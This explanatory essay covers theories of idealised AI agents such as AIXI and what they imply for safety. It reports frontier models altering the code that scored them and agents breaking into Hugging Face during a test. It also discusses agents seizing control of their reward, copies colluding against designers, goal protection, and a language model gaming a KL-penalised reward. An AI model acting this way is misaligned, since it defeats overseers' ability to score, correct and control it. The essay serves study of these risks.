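In 2014 Soares described a game that AIXItl would lose however often it played. He set it in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots carry simple computers that other robots can inspect. The player's robot, Rob, has cargo worth $1, and another robot, Omega, has cargo worth $100. Omega is willing to swap but wants a guarantee. Simulating Rob would take too long, so Omega reads the first eight registers of Rob's computer and swaps only if they contain a short, simple program that will drop Rob's cargo on the next step and then wait.

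A tiny program written for this game wins every time. AIXItl never wins, because it controls only the register that holds Rob's next action, while Omega's guarantee requires changing the registers that hold Rob's program. Unlimited computing power would not help, so a full AIXI would lose too.

In his second game, Rob and Omega each get 2 if they cooperate. Rob can instead exploit Omega, which gives Rob 3 and Omega 0, but finding out how takes a long calculation. If Omega defects, both get 1. Omega doesn't read Rob's code, but it can feel the heat from his processor and defects whenever the processor warms up. AIXItl, playing as Rob, always gets 1 because it runs a vast number of programs in every cycle and can't compute less.

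One reader pointed out that Rob could run hot all the time and still cooperate, which would make the temperature useless as a warning. Omega would then gain by cooperating as long as Rob cooperated more than half the time. But this works only if Omega is willing to change its rule, and Soares's Omega isn't.

Others blamed the way Soares had connected AIXItl to the robot, arguing that it could rewrite itself if its actions went into the program registers. Soares answered that the machine would stop being AIXItl after the first step, so the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply. It might also replace itself with something useless before learning how its own computer worked. Another reader proposed keeping AIXItl in a protected backup. It would write a temporary program that was certain to finish, and the backup would take over again after the robot ran it. Soares accepted that a useful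 variant probably exists, but thought it simpler to study self-modification with a model designed for the purpose.

### Where the two sides agreed

Some defenders thought the critics were making the much stronger claim that Solomonoff's method of prediction can't learn facts about its own hardware that people could learn easily. That would be strange, because the method considers every computable pattern in its data. Suppose that after cycle 718 a fault swaps the controls for the robot's arms, so that the command for the left arm moves the right one. An AIXI specialist pointed out that this is just another computable environment, and AIXI would discover the fault by observing what its commands do.

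AIXI also has hypotheses in which its actions stop affecting the world after some event and a different program controls the robot from then on. In principle, it could use these to plan for a rewrite of its own code. But the new program has to be computable, so it can't be another AIXI. AIXI would also have to find the right hypothesis credible before the rewrite, because later observations would come too late to affect the decision.

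One objector changed his mind about part of this when he worked through an example and found the Cartesian boundary he had doubted was there. He imagined an environment program that simulated the robot in detail, including the camera, the wiring and the waste heat from the processor. At the wire that carries the next action, the program has to use whatever action AIXI's planner is considering, not the one the simulated processor would produce. Simulated damage to the processor therefore has no effect on what AIXI expects itself to do.

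Soares said he had never claimed that the predictor couldn't learn about its hardware. He had claimed that AIXI leaves out something important about agents in the world, and that building AGI takes more than approximating AIXI better. The objector agreed with both claims. Several people also agreed that AIXI has no guarantee of performing well when mistakes can be permanent, which is true of any agent. The dispute was therefore smaller than it had seemed, and the remaining disagreement was more about AIXI's planning than its learning.

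This weakness would still matter if AIXI had a perfectly friendly goal. Suppose it runs a hospital and wants exactly what is best for the patients, but a technician plans to replace its software overnight with a version that has a faulty goal. Unless AIXI already believes one of the hypotheses about a new program taking over, it expects to choose the best actions tomorrow, so it has no reason to stop the technician. For the same reason, it would see no value in shielding its processor from a cosmic ray. The Löbian obstacle makes it hard for a Gödel machine to prove that its successor is trustworthy, but AIXI may not even recognise that it has a successor.

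It would be unwise to rely on AIXI destroying itself as a safeguard, although one reader thought that an AI foolish enough to do so would only be a waste of money. An agent can seize its reward with a good model of keyboards, cameras and people, and AIXI could learn about all of these before it encountered anything that could destroy it.

### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

The first repair is to give the agent hypotheses that include agents like itself. This is hard because each agent's policy depends on its predictions of the other's. If two agents predict each other by running each other's programs, neither ever finishes. Suppose each instead has a list of policies that the other might follow. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's list changes the second agent's beliefs, so it may choose a new policy that isn't on the first agent's list. Adding that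 one may change the first agent's policy, and so on. The lists therefore have to contain, from the start, the policies of agents that use those lists. Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs have a grain of truth if they give the true hypothesis positive probability.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a solution in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An ordinary oracle can tell whether a program halts, but not always if the program consults that oracle. A reflective oracle can answer questions of the form "does program $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $q$?" even when $T$ consults the same oracle.

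The paper proves that an oracle exists that meets this definition for all programs at once, even though $T$ could ask about itself and do the opposite. Suppose $T$ asks whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, $T$ prints 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that borderline case the definition allows either answer.

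Also in 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used such an oracle to define reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult the oracle, and the agent is itself such a program, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it or copies of it. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so a machine with a source of random bits can approximate reflective AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, and note that nobody has proved as good a result for choosing AIXI's exact best action.

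Reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computing power. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant observe in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that such agents know every consequence of their own beliefs, which no physical computer could. Wyeth and Hutter add that it isn't clear how such an agent would treat self-improvement. An agent that can already compute everything it needs has little reason to want a faster processor, so it may be a poor model of agents that do want one.

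The oracle also doesn't ensure that an agent will cooperate with its copy. Agents that use it can follow causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, and the paper connects their behaviour to Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, so two such agents could predict each other perfectly and still get 1 each.

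### Treating one's own actions as data

A more direct fix is to have Solomonoff's method predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI, and say researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. Joint AIXI applies the universal prior to the whole history of actions and percepts, so the same program may explain both why the agent presses a button and what happens when it does.

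As a result, the agent's own choices become evidence about which world it is in. In an invented example, two worlds are equally probable. In the first, the agent presses button A 90% of the time, and A gives a reward of 1. In the second, the agent presses A 10% of the time, and A gives a reward of 0. Button B gives a reward of 0.6 in both worlds.

| Agent | Probability of the first world, if it presses A | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
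|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Joint AIXI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |

Joint AIXI reasons that if it presses A, it is probably in the world where it usually presses A, which is also the world where A is rewarded. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news if you learned you had taken it. It can be a mistake, for example when an experimenter sets A's reward by tossing a coin, because the button someone presses doesn't affect how the coin landed. But if the actions and rewards have a common cause, as they do when the other player is a copy, ignoring the connection can reduce the agent's reward.

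Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability the predictor assigns to the whole record of rewards shrinks to zero. Standard AIXI's predictor doesn't have this problem, because it always assigns that record at least the prior weight of the rule "reward equals action".

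No program can generate the troublesome sequence. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them, because joint AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent would behave badly in an ordinary world.

More encouragingly, they also show that if the predictor rescales its probabilities to sum to one, it eventually predicts the next percept with near certainty in any deterministic environment that continues forever, whatever the agent does. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) studies the related question of whether a predictor with a reflective oracle can compete with a strategy that specifies only part of the process behind the data, such as a rule for percepts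 that leaves the agent's actions open. Joint AIXI uses Solomonoff's prior and is not computable, and neither theorem about it bounds how long learning takes.

### Universes that include the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines joint prediction with a grain of truth. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that generates the agent's actions and percepts. That universe may contain other agents that are trying to predict the agent. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even when the other agents are also learning and changing.

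Like joint AIXI, these agents treat their choices as evidence. Suppose one thinks another player is 90% likely to make the same move as it does in the prisoner's dilemma above. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it cooperates. This is irrational in classical game theory, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for an agent that knows others may think the same way. They prove that agents with a grain of truth approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs may be wrong. Agents need further conditions to approach an equilibrium based on how similar they really are.

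They also prove that Solomonoff's preference for short programs leads an agent to expect some similarity between itself and the rest of its universe. If two unrelated agents each take 1,000 bits to describe, describing both takes about 2,000. Two identical agents need only 1,000 bits and a short instruction to use the description twice. A copy is therefore vastly more probable than any particular unrelated agent. It isn't necessarily more probable than all possible unrelated agents combined, so an agent would usually need evidence before it trusted another player to match its move.

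To give their agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to whole universes. They also introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and prove that it exists. It can predict universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. Like Solomonoff's prior, it is uncomputable because it covers every computable universe. These agents are ideals that a practical system might imitate. Meulemans and colleagues compare them to today's AI agents, whose underlying models also predict actions and observations in one sequence.

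These agents could handle Yudkowsky's game, but the anvil problem is harder for them. When one of them calculates its best policy, it replaces its prediction of its own behaviour with the policy it is considering. Much like AIXI, it therefore assumes that its future actions will follow that policy even if something has crushed its processor. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and others introduced in 2023, plans only the next action and predicts its later behaviour from experience. Such an agent could at least represent the possibility that it will act badly after an accident, but it would still need some reason to believe this before the accident happened.

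Better self-knowledge also doesn't make an agent friendly. All these agents still maximise a reward that arrives in their percepts, so they have the same reason as AIXI to seize control of it. Cooperation between copies could make them harder to control. If designers set one such agent to guard a copy of itself, the guard might expect the copy to reason as it does, and both might gain by working together against the designers.

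## What carries over to machines that can be built

Nobody can run AIXI, and AIXItl would take billions of years to choose a single action. A machine that people can build will approximate these agents at best, and is more likely to be a neural network designed without them in mind. The case for studying ideal agents first therefore depends on its fourth premise, that lessons about them also apply to real machines. Lessons about danger apply more widely than lessons about safety, because a proof of safety usually holds only for an agent that exactly fits the theorem's description.

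### Could anyone prove that an AI is friendly?

In a September 2006 blog post, which Yampolskiy quotes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Shane Legg wrote that it is hard to define "friendly", hard to prove that an AI is friendly, and hard to prove that no such proof is possible. He suspected that no one could prove an arbitrarily powerful AI friendly, because people can probably prove nothing interesting about an extremely complex system. He invited readers to show that he was wrong, or at least to define "friendly" formally. According to the blog Nintil, Legg thought he had the sketch of a proof, but it wasn't solid.

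He did prove a related result about ability. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that predict the next bit of a sequence, and asked what it takes to succeed eventually on every sequence that some program of up to $n$ bits can generate. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any computable predictor. Another program can run it and always print the opposite of its prediction, so the predictor gets every bit of that sequence wrong.
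2. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that succeeds on every sequence of up to $n$ bits must therefore be at least about $n$ bits long itself, however cleverly someone compresses it.
3. A proof that a predictor is this good is therefore also a proof that nobody can compress it to much less than $n$ bits.
4. Gregory Chaitin had shown that a consistent formal system can prove such statements only up to some fixed size. Beyond that size, a short program could search for the first proof that some object has no short description and print the object, which would then have a short description after all.

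Very powerful predictors therefore exist, but above a certain level nobody can prove that a particular program is one of them. This rules out a proof that a program is both friendly and powerful in Legg's sense. Proving that a program is friendly is still possible, since a program that never outputs anything is provably harmless. A reader of Nintil suggested proving only that if the AI is powerful, it is safe.

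Roughly speaking, the theorems about pessimistic agents and golden handcuffs assume an agent with exactly the right beliefs and prove that it is unlikely to cause a disaster, or never does. Ben Goertzel predicted in 2010 that such proofs would be possible only for "a fictitious AGI" that needs an infeasible amount of computing power. That description fits the proofs about AIXI's relatives so far.

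### No test works for every program

Rice's theorem rules out both a perfect detector of people inside AIXI's hypotheses and a perfect detector of dangerous programs. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved the second result directly, using a program that harms people only if some calculation ends.

The paper received a lot of press attention when it appeared in a journal in 2021. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge answered in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument leaves room for practical work on safety. Stuart Russell had already explained that such work is possible because developers choose what to build, and don't have to work out how to control a machine that arrives from outer space. They can write a program and its safety proof together, and discard any version they can't prove safe. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out,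 because it only concerns a procedure that has to give the right answer about every program.

Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts that it will help. A large machine learning conference might have 10,000 participants, of whom 100 attend the safety workshop. If those 100 are ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance that they build the first general AI is about 9%, which he concludes leaves a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI. But developers who ignore safety still choose their system's structure, and someone may be able to prove things about that structure, so the system is not arbitrary in the sense that Rice's theorem requires. His figures are a reason to worry about what developers will do, but they don't bear on what is mathematically possible.

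Several later papers apply the same mathematics to AI alignment, but to very different properties. They include *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026).

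| Paper | What "safe" or "aligned" means | What the proof rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | A judge program accepts the system's output for every input | A procedure that settles this for every AI model |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | The system never makes a false claim, but may decline to answer | A system that is safe, that people assume is safe, and that can solve everything people provably can |
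| Gumbau Mezquita | The system's behaviour has a chosen property that some programs have and others lack | A procedure that predicts whether the property will survive the system's next change to itself |

None of these definitions refers to what is good for people, and the first and third would apply equally well to an arbitrary property, such as never printing the letter q.

Melo and colleagues conclude that if a model always finishes its calculation, developers can add a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. This guarantees that the combined system is aligned, whatever the model does. Without a filter, developers could in principle test every input, but there are about $10^{301}$ possible 1,000-bit inputs.

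The guarantee becomes harder to keep when the model runs in a loop as an agent, since the loop may never end and the judge checks only one output at a time. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. With AIXI behind the filter, the judge would need to detect every harmful output, because AIXI would look for the accepted output that brought the most reward. Such a judge would need much of the complete friendly goal, which nobody knows how to write.

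Panigrahy and Sharan's result is less alarming than it sounds. In the simplest version of their proof, a program runs the AI on the program's own code. If the AI answers that the program always finishes, the program runs forever, and if the AI gives any other answer, the program stops immediately. A safe AI, meaning one that never makes false claims, can't answer that the program finishes, so the program does finish. Anyone who assumes that the AI is safe can therefore solve a task that the AI can't.

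The drawback is that the AI must decline to answer a puzzle built around its own answers. A program that depends on what a person says about it could trap her in the same way. The limit is related to the one Löb's theorem puts on the Gödel machine, since people outside the system can assume that it is sound, but the system can't prove its own soundness. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that looser definitions of safety and trust might avoid the conflict and still be useful in practice.

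Gumbau Mezquita argues that a filter or an exhaustive check isn't enough for a machine that rewrites itself, because a certificate for one version doesn't cover the next. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. That is too strong if it applies to every safety property. Suppose a translation system rewrites its translator every night but can't change a filter that deletes credit card numbers. Its behaviour may keep changing forever, but it will never print a card number. Gumbau Mezquita would rightly count this as giving up some generality.

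These theorems therefore don't rule out proving that a program is friendly if it was designed with a proof in mind. Such a proof would need a formal statement of friendliness, which is still missing, and the program would also have to be efficient enough to be worth running.

### An approximation that learned games

Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built the best-known working approximation of AIXI, described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). They kept the structure of AIXI's equation but replaced the two parts that make AIXI impossible to run.

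The first is the sum over all programs. Their agent instead considers every rule that predicts the next bit from at most the last $D$ bits of the history. Each rule is a tree. One tree might look only at the last bit, while another looks at the last bit and then, if it was a 1, at the bit before that. The agent predicts with the mixture

$$\xi(x\mid a)=\sum_{M}2^{-\Gamma(M)}\,P(x\mid M,a)$$

where $x$ is a sequence of percepts, $a$ is the sequence of actions, $M$ is a tree and $\Gamma(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe it. As in AIXI's prior, simpler hypotheses get more weight. There are 26 possible trees of depth up to 3, and 458,330 of depth up to 5. A method called context tree weighting computes the whole sum exactly with an amount of work per bit that grows only in proportion to $D$.

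The other impossible part is the search through every future. Instead, the agent samples futures at random and takes more samples for actions that have looked good so far. To make it explore enough, Veness and colleagues also had it take random actions, less often as training went on.

The agent received no rules, only percepts and rewards. It learned to find its way through small mazes and to play tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. It came close to the best possible score in most of these. It also learned a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only a small part of the maze. It stopped running into walls, looked for food and fled from ghosts, but did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

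This was good evidence that Hutter's equation could guide the design of a working program, but it didn't test whether such an agent would seize its reward. The trees couldn't usefully represent a computer, a keyboard or a trainer, and no move in Pac-Man could tamper with them. In terms of Cohen's argument, the agent was too weak to form the right hypothesis about its reward and had no actions that could exploit it.

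### An easy game that AIXItl may never learn

An approximation can also fail where the ideal agent succeeds. *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, an online post, describes a game that a child could learn. In every round the player sees a random-looking 512-bit string $h$ and presses either button 0, which pays nothing, or button 1, which pays a dollar. The player then sees a 256-bit string $s$. The string $h$ is always the output of SHA-512, a standard hash function, applied to $s$. The function is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it.

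AIXI should have no trouble. After a few rounds, it gives most of its weight to programs that choose a random $s$, show its hash $h$, pay a dollar if AIXI presses button 1, and then show $s$. When the next $h$ appears, these programs still fit what AIXI has observed, because some $s$ hashes to $h$. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it can work this out before seeing $s$.

AIXItl follows a candidate program only if there is a proof that the candidate never overestimates its own reward. To justify a high estimate for pressing 1, the candidate must in effect show that programs with enough weight fit the whole history, including the current $h$. It can't show this for the simple hash programs because it hasn't received $s$ yet. Finding $s$ by trial and error could take about $10^{77}$ attempts, or more than $10^{51}$ years at $10^{18}$ attempts per second.

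The candidate can fall back on programs that use the hash rule in all earlier rounds but print the current $h$ as a random string. These need 256 extra bits for the longer string and a few more to identify the round. But they treat the present round as an exception, and in an exceptional round the payment might change too. A program in which button 0 pays this time agrees with everything so far, so no amount of past experience is evidence against it.

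The universal machine determines which kind of exception has more weight. If it makes the program with "0 pays this time" two bits shorter than its rival, the candidate will favour button 0 by odds of 4 to 1. It will then earn nothing, see $s$, learn that the hash rule held, and make the same mistake in the next round.

A commenter objected that AIXItl should still do well, because the hash doesn't affect which button gives the reward and the agent would do fine if $h$ and $s$ were both noise. The reply was that an agent that discovered $h$ was not a valid hash would have good reason to think the game had changed. AIXItl can't rule out that $h$ is invalid, so it acts as if it had made that discovery. Program lengths support the reply. A program that treats both strings as noise in every round needs 512 extra bits for each past round, or 5,120 bits after ten rounds, while a program with a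 single exception needs fewer than 300. Programs that treat everything as noise therefore have almost no influence.

The argument is informal, and with many universal machines AIXItl might press the right button anyway, but the gap it identifies is real. Solomonoff's method makes a limited number of serious errors because the true hypothesis keeps its weight, and an agent loses that protection when it can't tell whether the true hypothesis still fits the data. AIXItl has trouble because it requires a proof about something it has no time to compute, but not all bounded agents share this difficulty. The agent that Veness and colleagues built would probably learn this game quickly, because a very small tree predicts the reward from the button just pressed.

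### Does training make a model pursue reward?

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, and many of them have had reinforcement learning as part of their training. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to picture such a network as a weaker AIXI. The two use reward in different places. In AIXI's equation, reward is the quantity the agent maximises when it chooses an action. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, reward $r$ appears only in the rule that changes the network after it has acted:

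$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the change, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ after history $h$. The rule makes rewarded actions more likely, but it doesn't require the network to represent reward.

Suppose developers reward a cleaning robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, which might be a tendency to approach rubbish. Seizing control of the reward would score higher, but if the robot never did that during training, no update has strengthened that behaviour. A robot that understood its own training might even avoid seizing the reward, because the resulting updates would change what it cares about. An agent with a fixed goal refuses to replace its utility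 function for the same reason.

Turner's objection is a good reply to anyone who infers from AIXI's definition that a trained network must want reward, but it doesn't show that the network is safe. If the network cares about something other than reward, its developers may not know what that is. Cole Wyeth points out that the network is dangerous by default whether it cares about reward or something else.

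Wyeth and Michael Cohen also think the objection will weaken as training broadens. A tendency to approach rubbish helps with one task. A company that trains one model on programming, research, office work and thousands of other tasks rewards it for many unrelated things, which share the feature that success brings reward. A model that works out how its performance will be scored, and then acts to raise the score, can do well on all of them. Wyeth expects future models to keep learning during tasks that last for weeks. They would then receive rewards many times during a task, perhaps as part of their input, much as AIXI does.

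He considers several ways such a model might still come to pursue something other than reward. Its rewards might stop when developers deploy it. It might think about its own nature and stop caring about reward. Or it might have pursued a substitute all along, one that matched reward perfectly until something in the world changed, such as the start of a new year. Discussions with Cohen made Wyeth less worried about the last two. A model that coped with many changes during training learned to generalise well, and if a new date could disrupt its goal, one might expect it to disrupt the model's abilities too.

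That last step isn't very secure. Knowledge of physics or programming is useful for almost any goal, so a change could alter a model's goal but leave its abilities intact. Training also can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training task. Wyeth is unsure whether there is a problem here, but says developers shouldn't assume there isn't.

Some evidence suggests that real models try to influence their scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that frontier models had sometimes altered the code that scored their work. In August 2026 it concluded that OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. Turner can explain such behaviour as a habit that training rewarded, while Cohen can explain it as the pursuit of reward. The distinction would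 matter if a model had a chance to take permanent control of its reward, because a habit learned in tests might not lead it to do so.

### A theory checked on a language model

Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Russell (2024) tested a different lesson from universal agents in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Developers usually start with a language model trained to imitate human text, then train it with rewards while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. They hope a model that stays close to human text won't do anything a decent person wouldn't do.

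The usual penalty, known as the KL divergence, measures how much less probable the new model's text is under the original. Let $\pi$ be the new model and $\xi$ the original. If $\xi$ is a Bayesian mixture that gives the policy $\pi$ a weight of $w$, then $\xi(x)$ is at least $w\,\pi(x)$ for every text $x$, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)=E_\pi\!\left[\log_2\frac{\pi(x)}{\xi(x)}\right]\le\log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

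The bound doesn't depend on the length of the text. If $w$ is $2^{-30}$, the total penalty is at most 30 bits, whether the text is a hundred words long or a million. Developers who tolerated an average of a hundredth of a bit per word would allow 10,000 bits over a million words.

In some of the imitator's hypotheses about people, a person behaves normally until something unprecedented happens, then starts to do whatever brings the most reward. Past behaviour can't be evidence against such a hypothesis, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the event and the new behaviour are both simple to describe, the hypothesis keeps a reasonable weight. A reward-seeking agent can therefore wait for the event, or cause it, and then depart from human behaviour with only a small total penalty. The golden handcuffs design uses the same kind of hypothesis to make an agent cautious in new situations, but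 here it weakens a safeguard.

To test whether this was relevant to real systems, Cohen and his co-authors trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a conversation with a student, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The trained model often stopped writing anything, where a human teacher might have tried encouragement. The first empty message is very unlikely in human text, so it brings a large penalty. After several of them, the original model predicts more silence, so each further empty message adds almost no penalty.

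The experiment fits the theory's prediction that a limited penalty will permit departures from human behaviour that are simple and easy to continue. It doesn't demonstrate the full argument, because silence in a conversation is harmless and, as Cohen and his co-authors acknowledged, the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the failure exactly as the theorem describes it.

They also proposed a remedy called "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator considers several credible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.001, the imitator gives it 0.001. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking a person for help. The remedy avoids the problem in theory, but it needs a reliable list of credible models,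 which an ordinary language model doesn't provide.

### Incentives and guarantees

Findings about universal agents vary widely in how much they depend on idealisations. Arguments about incentives assume a competent agent with a certain kind of goal, while most of the guarantees assume the exact agent in the theorem.

| Finding | What it needs | Does it apply to machines people can build? |
|---|---|---|
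| Seizing the reward pays over a long horizon | Pursuit of reward, planning, and a good chance of success | Yes, if they have these features |
| An agent protects its present goal | The ability to foresee what it would do with another goal | Yes, if they have a lasting goal |
| A pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to cause a disaster | Correct probabilities for hypotheses that no evidence has tested | Not as a theorem |
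| Golden handcuffs prevent simple new disasters | The universal prior and a large possible penalty | Not as a theorem |
| The Löbian obstacle blocks a successor | Decisions that require proof | Not to systems that rely on tests or learned judgement |

The difference is clear when an agent makes a small error in estimating a probability. In the earlier example of reward seizure, an agent with 10,000 steps left gained from the attempt whenever its chance of success was above about 91%. An agent that put its chance at 95% when the true figure was 97% would make the same choice. In the example of golden handcuffs, the agent should refuse a new scheme if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 10,000. An approximate agent that puts the chance at 1 in 20,000 when the correct estimate is 1 in 5,000 would accept the scheme and lose the protection.

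Errors of that size are likely, because the estimate concerns something that has never happened, so the agent has no data to correct it. Searching for good plans makes the problem worse, because an agent that compares a thousand risky schemes will tend to choose one whose risk it has underestimated, even if its estimates are right on average.

BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, falls between the two groups. Its safety theorem depends on a special prior and an unproven assumption about memory, but the room itself removes the incentive to influence events outside. It would do the same for a trained network, provided the network really pursued only the current episode's reward and correctly modeled when its rewards became final.

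The table also shows a drawback of working on theory before anyone knows what kind of machine people will build. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *the magnitude of his own folly*, Legg warned that people who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than the first powerful AGI. Another reader answered that there is no point in arriving sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both points seem right. Researchers spent years on the Löbian obstacle, which matters little for a language model, while reward seizure matters for any system that pursues reward.

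Wyeth suggests looking for practical versions of the properties that the safety proofs use. Developers might encourage a short horizon by training a model only on short-term feedback. They might imitate pessimism by combining several models, detecting when a situation is unlike the training data, and acting cautiously when the models disagree. The theorems would not cover these methods, so developers would need other evidence that they work. A model trained on an hour's feedback might still make year-long plans, and models trained on the same data might all miss the same danger.
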